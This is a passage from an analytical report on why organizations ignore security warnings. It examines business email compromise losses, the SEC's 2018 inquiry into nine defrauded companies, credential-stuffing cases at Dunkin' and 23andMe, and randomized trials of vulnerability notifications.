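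Others then repeated the totals as if all the money had been stolen. Insurance Journal (2018) reported an FBI estimate that such scams had led to $5 billion in losses since 2013. *SEC Warns Companies of Potential Internal Accounting Control Violations*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, gave the same figure next to an estimate of $675 million lost in 2017. At that rate, it would have taken more than seven years to lose $5 billion.

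Yearly reported losses are a better guide. *2024 FBI IC3 Report* (Britton, 2025), written for a company that sells email security, gives a 2024 loss of $2.77 billion, up 1,025% since 2015, which implies a loss of about $250 million in 2015. Its total for the decade is $17.1 billion, less than a third of the FBI's $55.5 billion, although the periods differ slightly. Reported losses reached $3.05 billion in 2025, about twelve times the implied 2015 figure.

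The two measures also show different trends. Exposed losses rose by almost $14 billion in the 14 months to July 2019 but by only about $4.6 billion in all of 2023, so their growth had slowed. Yearly losses were still rising in 2025.

Better reporting explains part of the twelvefold rise in reported losses. In 2017 the IC3 widened the category to include fraud against individuals who make wire transfers, and in 2019 the FBI attributed some of the latest increase to greater awareness of the scam, which encouraged victims to report it. Complaints to the IC3 about all crimes give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. They rose about three and a half times, from about 288,000 in 2015 to just over a million in 2025. Even if that whole increase came from people being more willing to complain, and BEC victims changed as much as everyone else, BEC losses would still have grown about three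 and a half times, before allowing for inflation.

This is only a rough check, because the FBI was publicizing BEC in particular, and its victims may have become more willing to report than other victims. But the average loss per complaint was about $101,000 in the first count and $123,000 in 2025. If most of the growth had come from victims of small thefts who previously wouldn't have reported them, the average should have fallen. Much of the increase was therefore probably real, though it was far smaller than the headlines suggested. Nobody can say how much larger it would have been without the warnings.

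### Nine companies that already had rules

The best evidence of what went wrong inside companies comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed on American stock exchanges. In October 2018 it published an investigation of nine listed companies that had fallen for BEC. Each lost at least $1 million, and two lost more than $30 million. Together they lost nearly $100 million, "almost all of which was never recovered", according to the SEC, as quoted by the compliance blog First Reference.

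One defrauded company made 14 transfers over several weeks on the orders of a fake executive. It lost over $45 million and stopped only when a foreign bank raised the alarm. Another paid a fake supplier eight invoices, worth $1.5 million, over several months, and found out when the real supplier complained that it hadn't been paid.

Scammers who posed as executives were not very convincing. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *After investigation, SEC issues cyberfraud alert* (2018), their emails often had spelling mistakes and usually went to mid-level staff who rarely dealt with the executive. The scammers demanded secrecy and speed, and one claimed that the deal was "in coordination with and under the supervision of the SEC". Scammers who posed as suppliers were more convincing because they wrote from real suppliers' hacked accounts.

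All nine companies had procedures that should have helped. They required certain levels of approval for payments, management approval for outgoing transfers, and verification of changes to suppliers' details. The magazine CFO describes how these failed:

- An accounting employee was supposed to get a second authorization for transfers. He or she told subordinates, who weren't qualified to give it, to sign.
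- Another employee misread the company's authorization matrix, the table of who may approve how much, and approved payments at a level reserved for the chief financial officer.
- At two companies the chief accounting officer started the payments after an email from a fake executive.

A second signature protects a company only if the second person is free to refuse the request and has some reason to examine it, so a subordinate who signs because the boss asks doesn't add a check. In many cases employees didn't question a request, even one that was, in the SEC's words, "clearly outside of the employee's domain" (quoted in Chabinsky, Rutta and colleagues, *Stop Payment*, 2018).

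These companies had completed most of the seven steps between a warning and a working defence. They had rules and had presumably paid for them, but they failed at carrying them out and checking them. However, the SEC examined only companies that had lost money, not those that received similar emails and refused to pay, so we can't tell from its findings how often such rules worked.

### Why the SEC published a report and brought no cases

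The law requires listed companies to keep accounting controls good enough to give "reasonable assurances" that money leaves only with management's authorization. The SEC didn't say whether any of the nine had broken it, and wrote that it was not suggesting that every victim of such a scam had done so (quoted in Morrison, *SEC to Companies*, 2018). It decided against charges in light of the circumstances and of how the companies responded when they discovered the fraud (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Shearman & Sterling on Whether a Cyber Breach Can Be a Violation*, 2018). All nine had tightened their procedures after discovering it.

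The SEC used a Section 21(a) report. The law firm Parker Poe (2018) describes these reports as a way to give the whole market general guidance after investigating particular companies, especially when the SEC has decided not to bring a case. The SEC's *Reports of Investigations* lists only five between May 2013 and October 2018, including this one.

Chabinsky and colleagues were struck that the SEC brought no cases against the companies, even though the threat was well known and cheap controls could have stopped it. They took the report as a sign that the SEC wouldn't second-guess companies that had designed their controls in good faith, but might well bring cases in future.

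The SEC told companies to "calibrate" their controls to current risks and left the choice of controls to them, since they knew their own business best. This is sensible for a regulator of thousands of very different companies, but it meant that the agency with power over them was vague about what to do. The FBI had given specific advice since 2015 but could not require companies to follow it.

It is hard to tell how much the report changed. In August 2024 Orion S.A., a listed maker of carbon black, disclosed that a criminal scheme had led to transfers of about $60 million. According to TechRadar's *A bank wire transfer scam cost this company millions*, the scheme involved several transfers and targeted an employee outside top management, much as in 2018.

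### A supplier changes its bank details

The SEC only briefly described how fake-supplier fraud works. The example below follows that description, but the manufacturer and its foreign supplier of metal castings are invented. As in the real case, the eight invoices total $1.5 million, or about $187,500 each.

1. A criminal gets into the supplier's mailbox with a stolen password. MFA on that mailbox would probably keep him out, but only the supplier can turn it on.
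2. Writing as the supplier, he asks the manufacturer's purchasing clerk for copies of its open orders and unpaid invoices. The clerk might wonder why a supplier needs copies of its own invoices, and a phone call here would end the fraud. But suppliers do lose paperwork.
3. He returns a genuine invoice with a new account number and asks the clerk to update the supplier's details. This is the best place for a check. If the clerk phones the supplier on the number in the original contract, the supplier will say that it hasn't changed banks.
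4. The clerk forwards the request to the accounts department, which keeps the supplier records. The request now comes from a colleague, so it looks safer than it did before. The accounts department can stop the fraud by making its own call, whoever passed on the request, and by having a second person approve the change. Corporate Compliance Insights also advises that the person who sets up a supplier in the system shouldn't approve payments to it.
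5. The invoice falls due. A manager compares it with the order and the delivery note, and everything matches, because the castings arrived and the price is right. Such a check is meant to establish whether the company owes the money, and it does. To catch the fraud, the system would have to flag the first payment to a changed account and hold it until somebody had phoned.
6. The bank sends the money abroad. As early as 2015 some banks told the FBI that they were holding customers' international transfers for longer to verify them. A bank that did so might have caught this one, provided that it asked somebody who then phoned the supplier.
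7. The real supplier hasn't been paid. If the manufacturer confirms each payment by phone or post, the supplier will reply that nothing has arrived, and the loss stops at one invoice. Otherwise it depends on how soon the supplier complains. According to McDermott's *SEC Expands Emphasis on Cybersecurity with Cyber Fraud Report*, criminals could often repeat the trick because suppliers were slow to act on late payments.

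Most of the checks that work bring in information the criminal can't alter. A second manager who reviews the same invoice and email will usually make the same mistake as the first, but a junior clerk can discover the fraud within minutes by calling the supplier's real phone number.

### Whose job was it?

In the example, the criminal deceives a purchasing clerk, and the accounts department then changes the record. The break-in happened at another company. The manufacturer's IT department, which probably reads more security warnings than anyone else there, has no part in any of the seven steps.

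Business email compromise looks like an IT problem because it arrives by email. Five of the fifteen items in the FBI's 2016 list were jobs for an IT department, such as registering web addresses similar to the company's own. An IT manager could do all five and reasonably feel that the company had dealt with the warning. But only one of them, digital signatures, could help against an email from a supplier's hijacked account, and only if the supplier adopted them too. The finance director could see a warning about email and assume that IT was handling it.

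Some companies had hired outside firms to pay their suppliers. Fortune (2016) reported on a lawsuit about an American company that lost control of $98.9 million in August and September 2015, around the time of the FBI's second notice. A criminal set up an email address resembling that of one of the company's Asian suppliers and wrote to the professional services firm that handled its supplier payments. The person who needed the warning therefore didn't work for the company whose money was at stake. The receiving bank, in Cyprus, discovered the fraud.

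Auditors didn't necessarily catch the problem either. American listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, but First Reference points out that this assessment is about whether the accounts are right. A company that loses $1 million to a fake supplier and correctly records the loss as an expense still has accurate accounts. Companies had a separate duty all along to safeguard their money, but it didn't come with the same yearly test.

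Banks had the last chance to stop a payment, but for most of the period since 2013 they generally sent wire and other electronic transfers by account number without checking that the account belonged to the named payee. Rules to change this came late. Such transfers made up 86% of the BEC payments in the FBI's figures for 2025. A clerk who entered the real supplier's name with the criminal's account number would therefore usually get no warning from the bank.

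## Why did companies not stop logins with stolen passwords?

Unlike business email compromise, credential stuffing doesn't require a mistake by anyone at the attacked company, because the criminal logs in with a customer's real password.

By 2011 there were signs that enough people reused passwords to make credential stuffing worthwhile. Sumit Agarwal, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense at the Pentagon, noticed attackers trying to get into the military's public websites with logins stolen from other sites. Attackers have little reason to keep doing that unless some of the logins work. Agarwal takes credit for the term "credential stuffing", according to a magazine article that Winant (2020) circulated on a security mailing list, *5 Tips for Fighting Credential Stuffing Attacks*. He also cofounded Shape Security, which sells defences against the attack and which Slice of MIT's *The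 Future of Personal Data Protection* dates to 2011. A manager who heard about the threat from Shape might therefore sensibly have wanted a second opinion.

### Nothing to patch

Websites already tried to stop password guessing by blocking any internet address that sent too many login attempts and blocking repeated wrong passwords on one account. In 2017 SecurityWeek described how a tool called Sentry MBA got around both defences. It tried each account only once and sent each attempt through a different machine in a botnet, a network of computers under a criminal's control. The tool could also read the distorted text that sites use to keep out automated visitors.

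Criminals can spread login attempts so thinly that limits on traffic from any one IP address never take effect. In May 2023, an attacker made about 193,000 login attempts on the genetic-testing company 23andMe in 16 days, according to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator. The attempts came from between 8,000 and 12,000 addresses, or one or two attempts per address per day, which was too few to trigger the company's limits.

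A company can detect credential stuffing by watching the overall rate of failed logins, even though each login looks ordinary. About 20% of logins to 23andMe normally failed, because real customers mistype and forget their passwords. At the peak of the attack, 30% failed.

In Federal News Network's *Be aware*, Dan Woods of Shape distinguished inadvertent vulnerabilities, such as a misconfigured program, from inherent ones, such as a public login form. The owner can fix the inadvertent kind. Before WannaCry, NHS Digital could tell hospitals to install one particular fix. Companies had no such fix for their customers' habit of reusing passwords, so a warning about credential stuffing had to recommend new checks, some of which would annoy customers.

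The company under attack may not know that criminals have its customers' passwords. Criminals had years to work on about 1.5 billion logins stolen from Yahoo before the two thefts became public in 2016.

### How many accounts does a stolen list open?

Criminals can make money even if very few stolen passwords work. If a criminal tries one million stolen pairs of usernames and passwords and 0.02% of them work, he gets into 200 accounts. At $5 each, the median price on one of the criminal markets described earlier, those accounts would sell for $1,000. Published success rates are all higher than 0.02%.

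| Source of the rate | Success rate | Accounts opened per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious assumption | 0.02% | 200 |
| Shape Security, 2017 | 0.1 to 2% | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Dunkin', five days in 2015 | 0.37% | about 3,700 |
| US health department briefing, 2019 | 1 to 2% | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 23andMe, May to September 2023 | 5.1% | about 51,000 |

The Dunkin' and 23andMe rates come from counts of actual attacks but differ by a factor of 14. The 23andMe figure is probably too high, because it counts successful logins and the attacker may have entered the same account more than once. The Dunkin' count relies on a contractor's analysis that Dunkin' disputed. Still, Shape's range looks fair, even though the company has an interest in alarming people.

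### Dunkin', 2015

Dunkin', the American doughnut chain, had an app where customers kept prepaid cards to spend in its shops. Another company, CorFire, developed it. Most public information about what CorFire told Dunkin' comes from a lawsuit that Letitia James, New York's attorney general, filed in September 2019.

TechTarget's *New York files lawsuit over Dunkin' breach response* follows her complaint closely. Dunkin' staff had recognized the attacks by mid-May 2015. CorFire notified the company in June and gave it a presentation in July. In August it worked out how to pick out the malicious traffic, and over five days it counted about 5.4 million attempts and 19,715 successful logins. It sent Dunkin' the results with recommendations for better security. (James dated the list to May, as Courthouse News' *Time to Focus on Cyber-Security, NY Tells Donut Chain* reports, but the later court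 order puts it in August.)

James alleged that after getting the list, Dunkin' didn't reset the passwords, freeze the prepaid cards or tell the customers. According to the complaint, customer service staff suggested to many people who reported thefts that they had fallen for a phishing message. In January 2018 more than 950 customers reported that somebody had broken into their accounts. Dunkin' hired a security vendor that March, 33 months after CorFire's first notice.

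In October 2018 attackers returned and got into about 300,000 accounts. This time Shape Security, Agarwal's company, warned Dunkin' and supplied a list of the accounts without being asked. Dunkin' reset the passwords but told customers only about "attempted login activity".

Dunkin' denied the allegations. In SecurityWeek's *Dunkin’ Donuts Sued by New York’s State Attorney General Over Data Breaches*, a spokesperson says that the attempts on the roughly 20,000 accounts failed and that the company's investigation found no wrongful access, so it had no reason to notify anyone. No court decided who was right. Under the New York Supreme Court's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2020), Dunkin' neither admitted nor denied the allegations but agreed to pay $650,000, reset passwords, write to customers, refund stolen balances and maintain reasonable defences against credential stuffing for six years.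 Akin Gump's *NYAG Reaches Settlement with Dunkin’ Over Cyberattacks* reports that Dunkin' still maintained that the case had no merit.

If the denial was sincere, the warning failed because Dunkin' didn't believe it. That is possible, since a login with a stolen password looks the same as one by the customer. But CorFire had supplied a list, and Dunkin' could have tested it in an afternoon by phoning a few dozen of the people on it.

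The sums stolen were also small. James alleged that in 2015 thieves took tens of thousands of dollars from tens of thousands of accounts, which suggests a few dollars per account on average. Few customers would sue over so little, and a company that considered only the money would not have seen an emergency.

### New York, 2022

James's office then looked for other victims. For several months its staff monitored online communities devoted to credential stuffing and found thousands of posts containing logins that attackers had already tested. From these posts they compiled more than 1.1 million working logins for customer accounts at 17 well-known retailers, restaurant chains and food delivery services, and alerted each company.

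*New York Attorney General James Alerts 17 Companies to "Credential Stuffing" Cyberattacks*, a press release from her office reposted by the blogger Dissent (2022), reports that every company investigated and took steps to protect its customers. Most of the attacks had gone undetected until then. Nearly all the companies added safeguards or planned to.

James was reporting her own success, and "made plans" could mean very little. Still, 17 out of 17 is a striking result compared with what she alleged about Dunkin'.

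Her office also learned how attackers got around partial defences. Some companies made customers re-enter a card number before a purchase, but only for certain payment methods, and the attackers used the others. The office rated three defences as highly effective when properly set up: services that detect automated traffic, MFA, and logins without passwords.

### 23andMe, 2023

23andMe sells DNA tests by post and lets customers find genetic relatives among its other customers. Depending on the subscription, a customer who opted in, or anyone who got into that customer's account, could see up to 1,500 or 5,000 relatives' profiles.

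23andMe had every reason to know about credential stuffing by 2023. Such attacks had affected Nintendo, Spotify and Zoom in 2020 and PayPal in December 2022. Yet none of 23andMe's security tests had simulated one.

The attacker appeared at the end of April 2023, logged in successfully 9,974 times between 1 and 16 May, and copied relatives' profiles without anyone at 23andMe noticing. On 6 July more than a million successful logins, mostly to a single account, took the site down for a time. In late July the company noticed the attacker trying to move about 400 customers' profiles into other accounts. It switched off transfers, reset the affected passwords and concluded that an outsider had seen limited data in 19 American accounts.

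On 10 and 11 August somebody called "Anna" wrote to the chief executive through the customer contact page and claimed to hold data on more than 10 million customers. The security team found a picture posted on Reddit as proof, compared it with genuine pages and saw no differences. It still gave the report its lowest priority, the level for a lost laptop or ID badge, and closed it on 18 August as an apparent hoax.

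The team argued that the pictures didn't prove a break-in, because they showed the profiles of the chief executive and her former husband, who had both shared them openly. But the team checked only those two accounts. The ICO found no sign that anybody connected the messages with the events of July, or looked at the overall pattern of logins. One team member remarked that stolen data would presumably be on an invitation-only site that the team couldn't get into, and nobody followed this up. An advertisement worded much like Anna's messages had appeared on a criminal market on 11 August.

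At about the same time, the chief product officer raised concerns about the security of transfers and data downloads, and recognized that MFA would be the most effective protection. The company made no change. In September the attacker logged in another 4,500 times. On 1 October an employee saw customers' data for sale on Reddit, and the company confirmed the theft within days. The ICO concluded that the company could have carried out the same investigation in August.

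Counts of the people affected differ. 23andMe told the ICO that 18,856 British customers might be affected, then raised the figure to 77,412 and, in June 2024, to 156,204. The ICO's announcement, *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025), gives 155,592, which is 612 fewer. The lower number covers only people whose profiles the attacker saw because they were listed as another customer's relatives. The attacker also opened 611 people's accounts directly and reached one more person through a separate sharing feature. If none of these 612 people are among the 155,592, then 156,204 is the complete count.

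By late October 2023, the company had counted about 5.6 million people worldwide. Anna had exaggerated the number of customers, but by less than a factor of two.

The attacker read the profiles of more than 99% of the affected British customers through a relative's account, so a unique password on their own accounts wouldn't have protected them. 23andMe argued that these customers had agreed to share their profiles with strangers, and that claims of anxiety seemed "disingenuous". The ICO rejected this, saying that sharing a profile with other customers is very different from having it advertised to criminals. It fined 23andMe £2.31 million, or about £15 per affected British customer, after taking into account the company's bankruptcy filing.

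### Who sent the warning, and who paid

| | Dunkin' | 17 companies in New York | 23andMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | The app's developer | The attorney general | Its own systems, then apparently the attacker |
| How specific it was | A list of 19,715 accounts | Working logins for each company's accounts | Odd logins and transfers, then a claim with samples |
| Power behind it | None beyond a business relationship | She could sue | None until regulators became involved |
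| Who bore the loss | Customers, with refunds for those who complained | Mainly customers | Customers, most of whose own accounts stayed shut |
| What the company did | Nothing for years, allegedly | Investigated; nearly all added or planned safeguards | Handled each sign separately |

The attorney general and CorFire both sent lists of accounts that attackers could open, so specific information wasn't enough to make a company act. The most likely explanation for the different responses is the sender's power, especially as James could point to her lawsuit against Dunkin'.

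But the two cases are several years apart, and credential stuffing was much better known by the end of that period. In September 2020 the SEC's inspectors had issued an alert about its growth. The cases are also a skewed sample, because a company that acts on its supplier's warning doesn't end up in a complaint or a penalty notice.

In all three cases the company saw only part of the harm, and companies have only a weak incentive to spend money preventing losses that fall on other people. Customers who lost a few dollars from a doughnut chain's card might complain, but people whose ancestry data was for sale usually had no way of finding out.

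### The case against a compulsory second step

23andMe had offered MFA since 2019, and four years later 0.2% of its customers had turned it on. The company told the ICO that it had kept MFA optional to make sure customers could get into their accounts, because they tended to be older and less likely to have basic digital skills.

Companies had a commercial argument against requiring a code at login. The attacker opened at most 14,601 of about 14.9 million accounts, roughly one in a thousand. A compulsory code would also have inconvenienced the other 999 customers in every thousand. If one customer in a hundred had given up because of it, the company would have lost 149,000 customers, ten times the number of accounts the attacker opened. The argument is stronger for a shop, because its customers can go to a competitor that doesn't ask for a code. Before large platforms made MFA the default,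 any company that required a code risked seeming more awkward to use than others.

However, 23andMe showed the ICO no survey or trial to support its fears, and the one-in-a-thousand figure leaves out the millions of relatives. Attacks also drive customers away. IT professionals in a survey cited by HHS estimated that credential stuffing cost $4 million a year per organization, including $1.6 million from lost customers.

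Microsoft's 2019 research, which the ICO cited, suggested that MFA makes an account 99.9% less likely to be compromised. The ICO also thought the attack itself proved that MFA works, because the attacker got into none of the accounts that used it or that logged in through Google or Apple. This is weaker evidence, because only about 30,000 customers had MFA. Without it, the attacker would have got into about 30 of their accounts at the general rate, and people who turn on MFA probably reuse fewer passwords anyway.

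23andMe also neglected defences that most customers would never have noticed, which inconvenience can't explain. It compared new passwords with a list of only 20,000 leaked ones, although a free service offered more than 500 million. It was already paying for a security product that could check logins against over 14 billion stolen ones, but had not switched that feature on. Its head of security learned of the feature in November 2024, during an interview with the regulators. The company later said the feature wouldn't work with its customized website, but did not explain why.

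On 9 November 2023, 23andMe began requiring everyone who didn't log in through Google or Apple to enter a code sent by email as a second login step. It later let customers register a trusted device for 400 days, presumably so that they would rarely have to enter the code.

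## How many organizations act when told directly that they are exposed?

All 17 companies that New York's attorney general notified directly in 2022 acted, but she had the power to sue them, which most people who find a flaw in somebody else's network don't have. Most threat intelligence also isn't addressed to a particular organization. Wijitrisnanto, Abuadbba and colleagues report in *DisCTI* (2026) that 98% of entries on one platform where companies share threat intelligence have no label for the industry they concern.

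Since 2014 researchers have run trials to measure how operators respond when a stranger warns them about a flaw. They scan the internet for machines or websites with a particular flaw and look up a contact for each one. They write to a randomly chosen group, leave the others alone for a while, and keep scanning to see who fixes the flaw. Many operators fix flaws without any warning, for instance when they update their software for other reasons, so researchers measure the warning's effect as the difference between the two groups.

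### The early trials

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, became public in April 2014. Two and a half weeks later, researchers found about 589,000 machines that still had the flaw. They left out devices whose owners probably could not install a fix and emailed the operators of the rest through about 4,600 contact addresses, half on 28 April and half on 7 May.

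After one day, 20.6% of the first half had patched at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of the second half, which had not yet been emailed. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second half caught up once it received the email, and about 57% of each half eventually patched something. The email clearly sped up patching, but the results don't show whether it raised the final total, because by then everyone had received one.

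All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done some work on it. Machines most often stayed vulnerable because the operators had missed them or didn't control them, so the useful part of the email was probably the list of machines. Besides patching, owners needed to replace their sites' secret keys, which Heartbleed could leak. In the following month, only about 10% of the vulnerable popular sites got new certificates, the files that tie a key to a site, and 14% of those kept the old key.

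Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested warnings about three less famous faults on about 12,000 contacts. The faults were industrial control equipment that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that guarded a machine's older type of internet address but not its newer one, and servers that criminals could use to multiply the traffic in attacks that flood a victim's network.

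Two weeks later, at most 18% of contacts who were sent the best version of the message had fixed anything, about 11 percentage points more than among those sent no message. For the third fault, the messages made no measurable difference, perhaps because earlier campaigns had already reached everyone willing to act. Most operators who fixed something left other machines exposed.

For *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues wrote to the owners of more than 20,000 websites in February 2017. Some sites had left a Git folder open to the public, which can expose source code and passwords. Git is a tool programmers use to track changes. Other sites ran an outdated version of WordPress, software for building websites. Six weeks later, the messages had nearly doubled the share of Git sites that were safe but barely changed the share of WordPress sites that were safe.

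The same group's first campaign, in January 2016, had a similar pattern. The messages hardly changed the fix rate for WordPress flaws, but raised it nearly sixfold for flaws in individual sites' own code. WordPress can update itself, so many sites are fixed without their owners knowing, and nobody may be looking after the rest. No automatic update exists for a flaw in a site's own code, and the owner may not hear about it unless somebody writes to them.

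### Higher response rates in Germany

Two German trials had much better results. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) describes one from June 2018, involving 1,359 operators whose websites accidentally published private information, usually a page listing the server's software and settings. The researchers took each operator's address by hand from the contact details that German law requires on websites. After a month, 48.9% of the operators they notified had fixed everything, compared with 4.3% of those they had not notified.

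*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) reports a study begun in July 2019 of 4,594 website owners, some of whom were notified of a privacy problem. Their sites used Google Analytics, which counts visitors, without a setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. A German court had ruled that using it this way broke data-protection law. After about two months and one reminder, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the others. Seven months later, only 3.5% of the repaired sites had lapsed.

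| Year and fault | Measured after | Fixed, notified | Fixed, not notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Heartbleed | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| 2016, exposed control equipment and firewalls | 2 weeks | up to 18% | about 7% |
| 2016, WordPress | about 5 weeks | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 2016, flaws in a site's own code | about 5 weeks | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| 2017, WordPress | 6 weeks | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| 2017, exposed Git folder | 6 weeks | 24.1% | 13.0% |
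| 2018, leaked server information | 1 month | 48.9% | 4.3% |
| 2019, Google Analytics setting | about 2 months | 56.6% | 9.2% |

The first two rows count anyone who fixed at least one machine, while the 2018 German row counts only operators who fixed every fault on every site, so the German results are even better than they look beside the older ones. But the German faults were also easy to fix without breaking anything else, whereas patching a hospital's MRI scanner can be hard and may break something else.

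People who act on a message usually act soon. In the firewall trial, by the fifth day, notified operators were fixing machines no faster than before. In the 2019 trial, most of the repairs came within ten days. Among owners who tested their sites with an online tool and fixed the fault, half did so within about two hours of their first test. Others can take much longer, even when the flaw is well known. Maass and colleagues note that two months after Heartbleed became public, 3% of the million most popular websites still had it.

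### CISA's ransomware warnings

The US government runs a similar programme without a control group. A 2022 law required CISA to create the Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which began in January 2023, according to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot updates*. CISA looks for systems at critical infrastructure organizations with flaws that ransomware groups commonly use, and notifies the owners (CISA, 2023). It tells each organization that it is at risk, but that the warning is "not indicative of a compromise", according to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023).

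CISA sent 1,754 of these notifications in 2023, as Edwards (2024) reported in *CISA Helps Critical Infrastructure Organizations Prevent Ransomware Attacks Through Pilot Program*. In 49% of cases, or about 860, the owner then patched the system, took it off the internet or found a workaround, according to TechRadar's *CISA is rolling out its ransomware warning program soon*.

Some of those owners would have acted without a warning. The warnings account for about 22 of the 49 percentage points if CISA's recipients would otherwise have acted as often as the operators still waiting for an email about Heartbleed, and about 45 if they would have acted as often as the unnotified website owners in the 2018 German trial. The lower estimate is probably closer, because criminals were already using these flaws and critical infrastructure operators have more reason to watch for them. Either way, about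 half of the notifications led to no repair, although the sender was a government agency and the threat was ransomware.

CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)* is based on the assumption that most organizations may not know they have a flaw that ransomware groups use. The trials partly support this. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 46% of respondents already knew about the fault, and only 16% had tried to fix it.

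The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of security flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and notes which ones ransomware groups are known to use. In 2025 it added that note to 59 flaws already on the list without alerting anybody, according to research by the security company GreyNoise described in The Biggish's *CISA silently flagged 59 ransomware bugs in 2025 without alerting defenders*. One of the notes came 1,353 days after CISA first listed the flaw. An IT team that had put off a repair because no ransomware group was known to use the flaw would have learned of the change only by checking the list again.

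### Why recipients did nothing

*Make notifications great again*, a study of messages to the operators of misconfigured servers, notes that the sender may not find the right recipient, and that the recipient may distrust, overlook, ignore or misunderstand the message. To see at which stage their warnings failed, Stock and colleagues gave some of their emails a logo that loaded from their own server, so they could tell when somebody opened the message. The email linked to a full report on the flaw.

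| | Exposed Git folder | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites notified | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Email opened | 490 | 642 |
| Report also opened | 129 | 96 |
| Fault then fixed | 96 | 32 |

The second row is a minimum, because some mail programs block such images. But every email bounced for 13% of the Git sites and 15% of the WordPress sites, and spam filters probably stopped many more messages. The researchers recorded an opened email for only 10% of the Git sites that used Google's mail service, compared with 45% of those on Microsoft's and 37% of the rest.

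Warnings sent through intermediaries often went unopened. In the 2016 website campaign, the researchers gave some of their reports to national computer emergency teams in 20 countries. Ten of the teams replied but never opened a report. The five largest hosting companies, which were responsible for 2,082 of the sites, opened none either.

Recipients also distrusted the warnings. Companies teach staff to be wary of unexpected emails with links, and a genuine warning from an unfamiliar university looks much like phishing. One operator told Stock and colleagues that they "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Nine recipients in the 2018 German trial phoned the researchers, although the messages gave no phone number, and one of them went through the university's main switchboard. The FBI had told companies to check a supplier's new bank details in the same way.

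Some people didn't understand the problem. In a survey after the 2019 trial, 19.5% of website owners said they hadn't known their site used Google Analytics. A few offered the researchers their login details so that they could fix the problem themselves, "if it is that important to you".

Others understood the warning but couldn't act on it or chose not to. Stock and colleagues wrote again to 360 WordPress operators who had opened the report but not fixed the flaw, and got 15 replies. Six thought a fix was unnecessary, for instance because they were about to stop using WordPress. Others said that an update might break their add-ons, or that they had only registered the site's name and weren't responsible for its content. Six operators told Li and colleagues that their odd firewall settings were deliberate. Some of the people who did nothing were therefore right, so a fix rate of 100% would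 be the wrong target.

WordPress operators who made the repair after reading the report had last changed their site's content an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for those who didn't. NHS Digital likewise noticed that the organizations that acted on its alerts before WannaCry were the ones already looking after their systems.

### What raised the response

Random assignment lets the German trials separate the effects of the channel, the sender and the wording. The 2019 figures below are for the first month, before any reminder.

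| Change to the message | Fixed without it | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter instead of email, 2018 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Letter instead of email, 2019 | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| Sent by law researchers instead of computer scientists, 2019 | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| Mentions the law and possible fines instead of privacy alone, 2019 | 30.4% | 49.9% |
| Describes possible attacks, by letter, 2018 | 64.3% | 51.9% |
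| Describes possible attacks, by email, 2018 | 39.3% | 40.4% |

Sending 500 letters cost about €400 and took five hours, not counting the time spent collecting addresses by hand. Reaching site owners was harder outside Germany. Stock and colleagues tried letters, phone calls, web forms, social media and hand-picked email addresses for 364 sites that had not responded to their first emails. After about 60 hours of work, 38 of the owners had opened the report and 19 of those had fixed the flaw. Of the 67 letters, 18 came back undeliverable.

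In 2019, a private citizen's messages did about as well as those from the computer scientists. The threat of a fine made the largest difference, even though the senders had no power to impose one. By the end of that trial, the best combination, a letter from the law researchers that mentioned fines, had reached 76.3%, compared with 33.9% for an email from the computer scientists about privacy.

More detail helped only sometimes. Li and colleagues found that a full explanation was about 56% more effective than a short note after two days, but the gap then narrowed and could have been chance. Describing possible attacks seems to have made people who received letters less likely to act. Maass and colleagues suggest that the description might have sounded like a scammer's pressure, or made the danger seem smaller than readers had imagined, but neither idea explains why the same words did no harm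 by email. Messages translated into German or Dutch did worse than English ones, partly because recipients found it suspicious that an American university would write to them in their own language.

The evidence on reminders is mixed. A second message made no difference in the trial by Li and colleagues. In the 2017 website campaign, the first reminder led to more repairs but the second didn't. In the 2019 trial, the share of repaired sites rose from 41% just before the reminder to 57% at the end of the trial, while the unnotified group gained only about two percentage points.

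Writing directly to operators usually worked better than going through official bodies. Two days after the first message about firewalls, 9.8% of the operators whom Li and colleagues had emailed directly had acted, compared with 3.1% when the message went through national emergency teams and 1.4% when it went through US-CERT, which may never have passed it on. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports the opposite for a flaw that lets outsiders alter the records that direct visitors to a website. An earlier attempt to reach the websites' owners had led to few repairs. After messages went through intermediaries, 54% of the servers were repaired, which protected 98% of the affected domains, presumably because a few servers handled most of them. These rates include any repairs that would have happened anyway.

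Google has the strongest channel for warning site owners, because it can also warn visitors away from their sites. Between July 2014 and June 2015, owners cleaned up 43% of hacked sites when Google only marked them in its search results, and more than 75% when it also contacted the owners directly. But Google could directly contact only owners who had registered for its webmaster service, and they were probably more attentive to begin with.

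### How much of the gap could better delivery close?

In the 2018 trial, 60% of operators who were emailed still had an unfixed site after a month, compared with 41% of those sent letters, a reduction of about a third. In 2019 the reduction was about a sixth. These are the most reliable estimates, because letters were assigned at random.

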